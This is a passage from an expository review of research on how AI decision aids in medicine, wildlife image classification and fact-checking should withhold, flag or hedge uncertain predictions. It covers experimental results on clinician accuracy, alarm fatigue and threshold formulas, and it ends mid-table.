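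Both explanations are plausible, but neither fits all the results. If clinicians were less inclined to treat a condition without a score, the rate of unneeded treatment should have fallen below the 40% seen without AI. The rate was 41%, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a drop, and false positive diagnoses were slightly less common. Clinicians also could not skip a condition, because the survey asked them to rate the likelihood of all three.

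The researchers had tried to prevent the first misunderstanding by requiring clinicians to confirm, before continuing, that a deferring AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Clinicians who passed this check may still have forgotten it twenty minutes later, or remembered it without changing how they weighed the evidence.

The order of the cases may also have contributed. Every clinician assessed the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or carelessness could have made them do worse on the later patients whatever the screen showed. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see all the scores or to see abstentions, so case order doesn't bias that comparison, but the rise in misses from 31% to 42% comes from comparing earlier patients with later ones. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Misses rose by about the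 same amount in both groups, so if fatigue explained it all, wrong advice would have caused no extra misses.

The results differed between subgroups, which the researchers explored without testing for significance:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions** | | | |
| 191 physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66% | 48% | 61% |
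| 78 clinicians with experience of decision support | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| 181 clinicians without it | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| **Missed treatments** | | | |
| 191 physicians | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 31% | 43% | 41% |
| 78 clinicians with experience of decision support | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| 181 clinicians without it | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Wrong predictions reduced accuracy most among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians. They regained most of that accuracy when the AI withheld the wrong predictions, but they missed about as many treatments as physicians did when the AI abstained.

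Experience appears to matter more for misses. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed two percentage points more treatments after an abstention than without AI, while the others missed 13 points more. Perhaps experience teaches people that a missing score carries no information about the patient. But the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. It also missed more treatments without AI, which makes its increase look smaller. The survey question asked about "a clinical decision support tool", which may not have used AI or ever abstained. Training users on abstentions before they rely on the aid is sensible, but this experiment did not test such training, because participants received at most brief instructions.

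Clinicians also rated patients as slightly harder when the AI abstained, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. Bondi and colleagues had guessed that their participants concentrated because the task seemed difficult. If the clinicians also tried harder, the effort did not help them find the missing diagnoses.

### Why the two experiments differ

When told that the AI had abstained, people spotting animals did 3.5 points better than with no message, while clinicians did seven points worse than without AI. The clinicians' drop may be due to chance. The results conflict more clearly on judgement, which the notice seems to have sharpened in people spotting animals, while leading clinicians to miss more treatments.

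The most important difference is probably how much the AI withheld. Each Serengeti picture involved a single question, so when the AI abstained, the screen showed nothing from it. The clinicians always had other scores to look at. They had to fill a gap in an answer that otherwise looked complete, and they could take cues from that answer about where to look. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that findings from whole-case abstention do not apply directly to this setting.

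Extra effort may also have been more useful in the Serengeti, because someone who looks longer at a photograph may spot a distant gazelle, while a clinician who rereads a patient's notes may still be unable to tell pneumonia from heart failure. The Serengeti participants may also have begun to favor one answer, either "animal" or "no animal", after a notice. Bondi and colleagues used similar numbers of pictures with and without animals and mainly reported overall accuracy, which can stay the same or rise while one kind of error becomes more common.

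*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, summarises a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI handed whole cases over to people. Delegation improved performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew that the AI was delegating. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving people the right cases, apart from any effect of telling them about the delegation.

No one has yet compared whole and partial abstention with the same users and the same cases. Until then, it is safest to assume that partial abstention carries an extra risk of misses. Aids that detect unusual inputs often avoid partial abstention because their detectors score the whole image and withhold every finding at once, as in the chest X-ray tool Chester. But whole-image abstention also withholds correct predictions. The adult software tested on children was usually right about air trapped around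 the lung but usually wrong about enlarged hearts. Withholding only the heart result would keep the more reliable finding, but it would also produce the kind of incomplete screen that the clinicians had trouble with.

### Uncertain predictions in fact-checking

Withholding a prediction also does harm when the prediction would have helped. This loss looks small in the animal-picture and hospital cases because the AI was right on only half of the withheld pictures and about a tenth of the withheld scores. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured the loss across the full range of AI confidence in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), using the fact-checking experiment that showed people were overconfident in their own information.

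Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024 that had no web access in this experiment, supplied a probability x that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of statements with x = 0.7 were true. They then estimated V(x), the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly.

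An AI that decides alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). People did worse than this when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best policy there was to let the AI decide. People did better between those values. At x = 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would be right 50% of the time.

For these uncertain cases, the designer can show people each prediction x or withhold it. People's accuracy is the average of V(x) over the cases if they see x, and V(x̄) if they know only the group's average probability x̄. V bends upwards, so the average of V(x) is at least as large as V(x̄), and showing the prediction is the better policy. But the difference is small because V is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69.

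A second round of the experiment, with 40 statements per participant, confirmed this:

| | AI decides the confident cases | People decide every case |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction shown** | 74.9% correct | 72.3% correct |
| **Prediction withheld** | 74.7% correct | 68.9% correct |

Withholding only the uncertain predictions (left-hand column) changes accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Withholding the confident predictions too (right-hand column) lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points. So nearly all the value of seeing the AI's prediction came from cases where the AI was confident.

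Another policy in the experiment is closer to how most decision aids might abstain, because such aids leave every decision to a person. Participants saw one of three probabilities, 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81, depending on whether the AI's own figure was low, middling or high. For every middling case they saw 0.57, which revealed little about the individual statement. Accuracy was 72.5%, practically the same as with the exact probabilities.

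Withholding the AI's prediction made people work a little harder, but the extra effort did not make up for the information they lost. When people decided every case, they spent about 48 seconds on a statement without the prediction and 45 seconds with it.

Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that showing or withholding uncertain predictions hardly affects accuracy. However, participants who did not see a prediction still saw a probability for the group, and nobody told them that the AI had abstained. The experiment therefore measures the value of the prediction but not the effect of telling people that the AI abstained, which could help, as in the Serengeti, or harm. The AI's probabilities might also no longer be accurate on unusual inputs, and showing them could then do much more damage.

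### When an answer is always available

So far, the users have all had to give an answer. In many situations, people can also decline, and whether an AI answers affects their choice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and counted how often people left the answer blank or said that they did not know. Some participants could consult an AI language model. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that the model's answers were almost always wrong.

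| Experiment | How the AI's advice appeared | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, from stored answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, from stored answers | 17% (21%) | 1% (2%) |
| 3 | On request, from stored answers | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

(Brackets show the results when participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.)

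The drop from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but the other four show the same pattern. Without money at stake, people with AI advice were right on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with the advice gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the third experiment, they asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and said "I don't know" more often. They still did badly with AI advice. They were right 16% of the time and declined to answer 8% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI lost about 3 cents.

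Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used unusual questions, and they caution that the effect might be smaller for an AI that is usually right. When they checked current models from the large developers, the models answered most of these questions correctly. The design still fits an aid that must deal with unusual inputs, because the user has seen fluent answers to every question so far and gets another one, in the same tone, on a question where the AI has no basis for an answer.

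None of the five experiments included an AI that declined by design, so they don't show whether one would restore people's own "I don't know" responses to 44%. Expecting that result would again assume that people whose AI abstains behave like people without AI. In the first experiment, the live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, but the researchers treated this as a fault to remove and did not report what people did next.

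With a chat assistant, people also have more choices after a refusal than a doctor looking at a blank field. They can rephrase the question, push for a guess, search the web or ask another assistant. A designer would want some of these, since a web search may well turn up a still from the film. But if half of the users turned to a second assistant that answered confidently and wrongly, and the other half behaved as if they had no AI, then accuracy after "I don't know" would recover only to about 24% by the figures of experiment 1b. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people consulted other sources, so we can't tell from their data which of these choices people make. A developer should find out by tracking users until they accept an answer, because counting refusals alone would treat a user who gave up and one who got a wrong answer elsewhere as equal successes.

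### Choosing between a flag and an abstention

The formula from the animal pictures can be turned into a general rule. Let a be the share of flagged cases on which the AI is right. Let g be the number of percentage points that users gain from seeing a right prediction with a flag, compared with seeing only an abstention notice, and let h be the number of points that they lose from seeing a wrong one. Withhold the prediction if

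(1 − a) × h > a × g, or equivalently a < h / (g + h).

With Bondi and colleagues' values of 5.1 for g and 8.7 for h, the dividing line is 63%. (They measured both without a notice on the screen. The line could be somewhat higher with a notice, since the loss from adding the prediction was then about three points instead of two.) An AI that is right on 81% of flagged cases, as in the running example, should therefore keep its prediction visible and add a flag. For a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, a is zero, so the aid should abstain.

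The value of h is large when users are unsure of themselves and easily led, and small when they can check the prediction. Flagging a numerical forecast has a further advantage, because users can adjust the number, as they did successfully in DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' experiments. If tests show that the value of a falls below the line as inputs become more unusual, a designer can have the aid flag moderately unusual inputs and abstain on extreme ones.

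When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the designer should calculate the expected harm under each message, counting misses and false alarms separately, rather than rely on accuracy alone. If the AI's errors on unusual cases are mostly false alarms, Jabbour and colleagues' results support withholding the prediction, which removed nearly all the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused. If the errors are mostly misses, withholding may achieve very little, and the case should go to a second reader who is clearly asked to look for the condition.

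A rule for withholding must also avoid revealing the prediction. Suppose the chest X-ray software hid its heart result only when it found an enlarged heart in a child. Doctors would soon learn that a missing heart result meant "enlarged", and the abstention would work like a flag without an explanation. To prevent this, the software would have to hide the heart result for every child, including those it correctly called normal. Leaving the result visible would probably be better, with a warning to the doctor whenever the result is "enlarged" that this finding is usually wrong in children.

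## Choosing what triggers the signal and where to set the threshold

A warning about enlarged hearts in children is easy to justify, because Shin and colleagues counted how often that finding was wrong. Nobody has such counts for every finding in every kind of patient, so most aids rely on a general score. The score can measure how unusual the input is, how uncertain the AI's prediction is, or how likely the AI is to be wrong on a case the user would get right. The choice of score determines which errors the flags can catch. How many flags the user must handle for each error caught then depends on the threshold.

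### What each trigger misses

A score for unusual inputs needs no record of past errors, so it can work from the day a hospital starts sending children's X-rays to software made for adult X-rays, before anyone knows how well the software reads them. It is poor at catching errors on ordinary cases, which make up 90 of the 120 errors in the running example.

A low-confidence signal catches some of those errors, since an AI is often unsure about cases like a faint shadow on an ordinary adult's X-ray. But it misses confident errors, such as the 88% score for a healthy baby's thymus. It also flags cases that the user can't answer any better. In a study by Bondi and colleagues, online participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing, on Serengeti pictures where the AI was unsure and wrong.

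Comparing the AI with the user is meant to avoid this problem. Bondi and colleagues did so when they chose which pictures their AI would withhold. If m(x) is the AI's score for the presence of an animal, it abstains when

θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂.

The researchers had volunteers' earlier answers to the same pictures. For any θ₁ and θ₂, they could calculate how accurate the decisions would have been if the AI had answered outside the range between them and a volunteer had answered inside it. They tried all pairs of values on a grid and chose the one that gave the most accurate decisions while leaving no more than a share r of the pictures to volunteers. The limit r reflects how much human work is available to a project.

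The volunteers' answers also show the most that any rule of this kind could achieve. The AI alone was right on 97.2% of pictures and a single volunteer on 96.1%. A perfect rule, which always picked whichever of the two was right, would have reached 99.4%. The AI was wrong on 2.8% of pictures and both were wrong on 0.6%, so a volunteer had the right answer for almost four fifths of the AI's errors. Bondi and colleagues set r at 1%, giving up some of the possible gain to save work.

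A rule fitted to past answers misses errors on kinds of cases that aren't in the record, and most records contain few unusual inputs. The answers also come from people who worked without the AI, as in other simulations of abstention. Finally, because users differ, a rule fitted to specialists' answers will give a junior doctor some cases that the AI would read better.

| Trigger | What the designer needs | Errors it misses | Flags that help little |
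|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | The training data | Errors on ordinary cases, and on unusual inputs that resemble the training data | Unusual cases that the AI gets right |
| Low confidence | The AI's probabilities | Confident errors | Cases that are just as hard for the user |
| Predicted error relative to the user's own | Past answers from both the AI and its users | Errors on kinds of case missing from the record | Cases on which this user is weaker than past users |

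A designer can combine these scores. Where there is a good record of both the AI's and the users' answers, comparing them is the best guide to where a second look will help. For cases the record doesn't cover, a score for unusual inputs has the advantage of not depending on accuracy figures that may no longer hold.

### Why most flags on rare cases are false

The detector in the running example flags 80% of unusual cases and 10% of ordinary ones. Flag precision depends on those two rates but also on how common unusual cases are. If π is the share of cases that are unusual, s the share of unusual cases that the detector flags, and f the share of ordinary cases that it flags, then

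flag precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The table applies the formula to the same detector in three places, each with 1,000 cases.

| Unusual cases | True flags | False flags | Flag precision | Chance that a flagged prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 28% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 19% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 11% |

A developer who tests the detector on equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images will get the results in the top row. A hospital where one patient in a hundred is a child will get the results in the bottom row with the same detector and threshold.

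In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue that because drivers are so rarely about to crash, most collision alarms will be false, even if the system detects nearly every real danger and has a low false alarm rate. Their paper is an analysis, not an experiment, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

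To keep 47% of flags correct when only 10 in 1,000 cases are unusual, the detector could flag no more than about 0.9% of ordinary cases, instead of 10%. Raising the threshold reduces flags on ordinary cases, but the detector also misses more of the unusual ones.

The last column falls less steeply than flag precision because the AI also errs on 10% of ordinary cases, so a false flag sometimes coincides with a wrong prediction. But with 10 unusual cases in 1,000, the AI is wrong on about 11.5% of flagged cases and 10.0% of unflagged ones, and a doctor would need to see several thousand flagged cases to notice the difference reliably. Of every 107 flags, 99 would be on ordinary patients.

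A threshold chosen at one hospital can therefore fail at another. A designer who can't adjust it for each site should at least estimate how many flags each site will get, and how many of those will be correct, before turning the flags on.

### When a flag is worth its cost

To set the threshold, the designer has to compare the benefit of extra scrutiny with its drawbacks. Flag precision alone isn't enough to decide this, because a missed error may kill someone, while a false flag may waste a few seconds.

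Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong on a case. Suppose that a flag raises the catch rate on such cases by g, that each uncaught error costs L, and that the extra scrutiny costs C. A flag then prevents an error with probability p × g, and it is worth showing if

p × g × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (g × L).

Suppose we measure effort and harm in checks, where one check is the time and effort of taking a second look at a case, so C is 1. Suppose also that a flag raises the catch rate from 1/2 to 2/3, so g is 1/6, and that a missed error is as bad as 60 checks. When the AI is wrong, a flag is then worth 60 × 1/6 = 10 checks on average. The designer should therefore flag cases with more than a 10% chance of error.

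The flags in the running example meet this standard. They cover 170 cases with 33 errors, so a flagged case has a 19% chance of error. The flags require 170 checks and produce benefits worth 330 checks.

Suppose that users grow tired of flags and the gain in the catch rate halves, to 1/12. A flag on a wrong prediction is then worth only five checks, so the chance of error needed to justify a flag rises to 20%. On average, the same 170 flags now give a benefit equal to 165 checks but take the effort of 170. The loss comes from the 90 false flags on ordinary cases, which include only nine errors and give a net loss of 45 checks. The 80 flags on unusual cases include 24 errors and still give a net gain of 40.

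A higher threshold may avoid the loss. Suppose the aid then flags 60 of the unusual cases and 10 of the ordinary ones, and users respond fully to this smaller number of flags.

| | Flags | Errors among them | Benefit in checks | Cost in checks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, full response | 170 | 33 | 330 | 170 | +160 |
| Lower threshold, halved response | 170 | 33 | 165 | 170 | −5 |
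| Higher threshold, full response | 70 | 19 | 190 | 70 | +120 |

A designer who measured the response in a short trial with few flags would expect the first row and choose the lower threshold. In service, users might respond as in the second row, because the threshold itself affects how they respond. Since the gain g depends on the threshold t, the best threshold has to satisfy t = C / (g(t) × L), where t appears on both sides. The designer can only find it by trying more than one threshold and giving users enough time to get used to each.

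This rule leaves out some costs. A second look can also turn a right prediction into a wrong decision. If users did this on a share w of the right predictions they re-examined, and such an error also cost L, the flag would be worth showing only if

p × g × L > C + (1 − p) × w × L.

The extra term can be large. If users wrongly changed 2% of the 137 correct predictions flagged in the running example, the loss would equal about 164 checks, enough to cancel the whole net benefit in the first row. The rule also leaves out any loss of attention to unflagged cases.

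L may also differ between kinds of error. It is usually larger for missed treatments, and abstention did not reduce those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether false flags wear people out

The halved gain in the example is an assumption based on the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz gave the effect its usual name in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, after the fable of the shepherd boy whom nobody believes when the wolf comes. Estimates of its strength vary across later studies, most of which concern alarms for physical hazards.

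*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid. The others had a voice alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

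| | No alarm | Perfect | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures without an alarm | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

(The detection score measures how well students told failures from normal readings.)

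Students with the alarm prone to false alarms did worse than students with no alarm, even though 56% of its alarms were true, compared with 47% in the running example. Students with the alarm prone to misses did about as well as those with none. The students who got false alarms also did worse at the other task, tracking the target, even before any alarm sounded. This was apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, which they didn't need to do because their alarm never missed a failure.

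These students seem more confused than indifferent. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring the alarms. They seem to have checked the gauge each time, which took longer, and they still wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms. A slow response to an alarm is a failure, but a flag on an AI's prediction is meant to make people pause and look again, so the response times are less worrying for a designer of flags than the detection scores.

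Each group had only about eight students, and a false alarm came every 75 seconds on average. Few AI aids would flag cases that often, except perhaps when someone works through a long list of them.

Professionals in real control rooms were less affected by false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records from five control centres around 497 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more ignored or late responses to true alerts, or more aircraft coming too close, which suggests that false alerts had not worn the controllers out.

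In the radar records, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they had probably seen the conflict themselves. This may explain the result, because someone who is already watching the traffic can dismiss a false alert at a glance and doesn't depend on the true ones. The students, by contrast, had to do a small calculation to check each alarm. Five centres are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

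Other air traffic systems have produced much higher rates of unnecessary alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances. They inferred this partly from whether and when controllers responded, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. The finding that controllers kept responding when about half of their alerts were false may not hold when nearly all of them are.

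The largest of these data sets comes from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It covers how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to more than 1.2 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a test. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

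Based on the first of these figures, two more reminders per visit would cut acceptance roughly in half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The halved response in the running example is therefore a reasonable case to plan for, although it isn't an estimate of how people respond to AI flags.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to a message over time. For six newly launched reminders, they found no decline in acceptance after the first months. But they cite another study in which the response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence is mixed, but the number of messages and their repetition may matter more than how long users have had them.

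These findings don't prove that clinicians overlooked useful reminders, because clinicians weren't randomly assigned to different numbers of reminders, and the extra ones may have deserved rejection more often. A low acceptance rate can mean that people are tired of a message or that they are right to reject it. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure responses to true alerts separately, as the air traffic study did.

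More recent work in hospitals points to similar problems. A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found 48 studies of alerts from worn sensors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff switched alarms off or avoided them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports from interviews that clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

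All of these studies concern hazards or reminders, and none tested a message that an AI's prediction may be unreliable. Users who act on an alarm can usually tell soon afterwards whether the action was right, but users who take a second look at a flagged case may never learn whether the prediction was correct. Because they may not find out that a flag was false, false flags could do harm more slowly and continue longer without complaint.

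Some lessons should still carry over. If a child has five X-rays in one week, an aid shouldn't flag the patient's age on each one, because the doctor already knows it after the first. A designer can also limit the number of flags per shift, much as Bondi and colleagues limited the share of pictures withheld, and choose the threshold that makes the best use of those flags.

### Two medical aids in daily use

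In Thailand, a Google AI that screened people with diabetes for eye disease declined to answer too often. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, which the AI could give in ten minutes.

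*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review) reports that the developers trained the AI on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review, *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Retinal Physician), gives a rejection rate of 8–39% in Thailand.

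Unusual inputs were common here, the opposite of the base-rate problem. Many of the rejected images may well have been as poor as the AI indicated, so flag precision could have been high. The problem was that a rejection meant the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Rejections frustrated nurses when they thought the scan showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

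Under the cost rule, if a rejection costs as much as five checks and the other numbers stay the same, the bar rises from a 10% chance of error to 50%. A specialist probably catches more errors than a nurse's second look, which would lower the bar. If the catch rate rose from 1/2 to 9/10, the benefit of rejecting a wrong prediction would be 24 checks, and the bar would fall to 21%. A designer can also reduce the cost of a rejection. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

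A later study at Thai clinics, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients and had specialists recheck every image as a safeguard. This is expensive, but the specialists' readings of the rejected images show how many rejections were worthwhile, which is the information needed to apply the rule. The study found that 31.5% of patients were referred for eye disease, an image the AI couldn't grade, or poor eyesight.

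The second case concerns false positives. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an AI that marks suspected bleeding. These marks predict disease rather than warn about the AI itself, but they interrupt the same users in the same way as such a warning.

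| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False positives are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false positives outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false positives make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| The AI reduces my risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
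| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds no bleed | 6.2% |

The 3.1% is the most worrying figure, because a radiologist who has overlooked a bleed needs to listen to the AI when the two disagree. But complaints about the time that false positives take suggest that many radiologists still check the AI's marks, even if they don't trust it. They may be behaving like the students with the unreliable alarm, who kept checking but took longer and were less certain as a result.

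Among specialists in brain imaging, 52% said that the time outweighed the benefits, compared with 24% of the other radiologists (p = 0.03). The difference fits the cost rule, since a specialist who misses few bleeds gains little from each mark but spends the same time on it. A single threshold may therefore be too low for the specialists and about right for the rest.

Many comments attributed the false positives to calcium deposits and image artefacts. A designer can reduce false positives by training the detector to recognise these recurring causes, without raising the threshold for everything else.

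The survey measured only opinions. People may not notice their own lapses, so the 6.2% in particular could be too low. Del Gaizo and colleagues also did not measure whether the radiologists missed more or fewer bleeds.

### Low confidence on a right answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tests misleading signals from an AI more directly. In the study, 184 people attempted 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles.

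On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label matched its accuracy, with high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading because the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. Low confidence on a right answer amounts to a false flag, meaning a flag on a correct prediction.

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label was accurate and by two points when the label was misleading. Low confidence seems to have put people off right answers. When the AI was right and people had started with a wrong answer, the odds ratio for staying wrong versus ending up right was 0.53 with high confidence, so most people switched to the right answer, and 5.96 with low confidence, so most did not.

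This is strong evidence that a false flag can make people reject a correct answer, at least when they can't easily check it. Participants in a pilot solved only about 26% of such puzzles alone, so most had little besides the label to judge the answer by, unlike a doctor who can look at the image again.

The experiment can't show how repeated false flags weaken people's response to a warning, because every participant saw a mix of matching and misleading labels. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. An AI with accurate confidence figures will still be wrong on one in five of the cases it rates at 80%, so even a well-calibrated AI would sometimes produce the combinations they call miscalibrated.

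The threshold also depends on calibration, since a rule like "flag above a 10% chance of error" works only if predictions with a stated 10% risk are wrong about 10% of the time. An AI's confidence is least reliable on unusual inputs, so the designer should use measured error rates instead of the AI's stated risk. To measure them, the designer can sort reviewed cases by score, divide them into bands, and calculate how often the AI was wrong in each band.

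### More than one level of warning

*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) proposed an alternative to the single threshold, an alarm whose colour or wording indicates how likely the danger is. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared these graded alarms with ordinary ones in a laboratory experiment where people did two tasks at once. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more often and did better on both tasks with them.

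Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied cockpit traffic alerts in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* and called for more research on the benefits of likelihood alarms. Evidence from clinical software is still limited. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts have proved feasible in single-site studies.

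In the running example, the designer could split the 170 flags at the higher threshold.

| | Flags | On unusual cases | Errors among them | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 70 | 60 | 19 | 27% |
| Weak flag | 100 | 20 | 14 | 14% |

When users respond fully to flags, both levels clear the 10% bar and the result is the same as with one low threshold. Having two levels helps when users are short of time. If a tired user responds half as much to every flag, the bar rises to 20%, and strong flags are still worth checking but weak ones are not. A doctor on a busy shift can then skip the weak flags and keep most of the benefit. With only one kind of flag, the doctor would have to check all 170 or choose among them without knowing which were stronger.

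This works only if users respond differently to each level. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, the odds ratio for staying wrong with the medium label was 1.44, between the values for high and low confidence. That is somewhat encouraging, because participants did not treat every label short of "high" as a reason to reject the answer.

A weak flag can also look like reassurance next to a strong one, although its 14% chance of error is higher than the 10.5% for unflagged cases. If the weak flag appears too often, users may start to ignore the strong flag too. Students in Dixon and colleagues' study let one kind of mistake affect their response to the alarm as a whole.

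Each extra level also requires its own error-rate estimate, and therefore more reviewed cases. If the AI was wrong on 10 of 100 cases at one level, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is below a 10% limit. Unusual inputs are rare, so most designers will have enough data for at most two levels.

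## Wording the message

A complete message covers what is unusual about the case, what that means for the prediction, and what the user should do. Many messages contain only one of these parts. The alerts in the interviews by Radensky and colleagues described an anomaly in a short phrase. Jabbour and colleagues replaced a score with the notice "The model defers to you", which covers only who decides. Users have to work out the rest and sometimes get it wrong.

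### How users misread short messages

One of Radensky and colleagues' alerts appeared when the AI's heat map focused outside the lungs, which suggests the AI was relying on the wrong part of the image. One physician thought the wording implied "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion", the opposite of what the researchers meant. The researchers concluded that the alert should first make clear that the AI is less reliable in such cases.

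The alert for unusual inputs drew other complaints. One physician felt that an AI "making an excuse for itself" was mostly a nuisance, and another had to reread the alert several times to understand it. But a third worked out without help that the AI had little data on children, so its results deserved less confidence and the reader should be careful. The three participants who knew most about AI rated this alert most favourably, perhaps because they could fill in what it left out.

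Longer alerts mostly didn't help. The longer alert for unusual inputs included two typical training images. Nobody described them as useful, although three participants thought they might help junior doctors or help with rarer diseases. The longer alert for low confidence included a bell curve that one physician expected to "confuse the average clinician". Extra text did somewhat better than extra pictures. Three of the eight participants found the heat-map alert's longer text helpful, while two disliked it.

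Some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have read "the model defers to you" as "condition absent". The survey's explanation of this message appeared only once, before the first case with AI. Repeating it beside each missing score might help, but the experiment did not test this.

### Doubt in the first person

Most experiments on the wording of doubt use AI language models, which can express it in ordinary sentences. For *I’m Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 online participants in September 2023 eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight.

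In one of these groups, the AI's answers never expressed doubt. In the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
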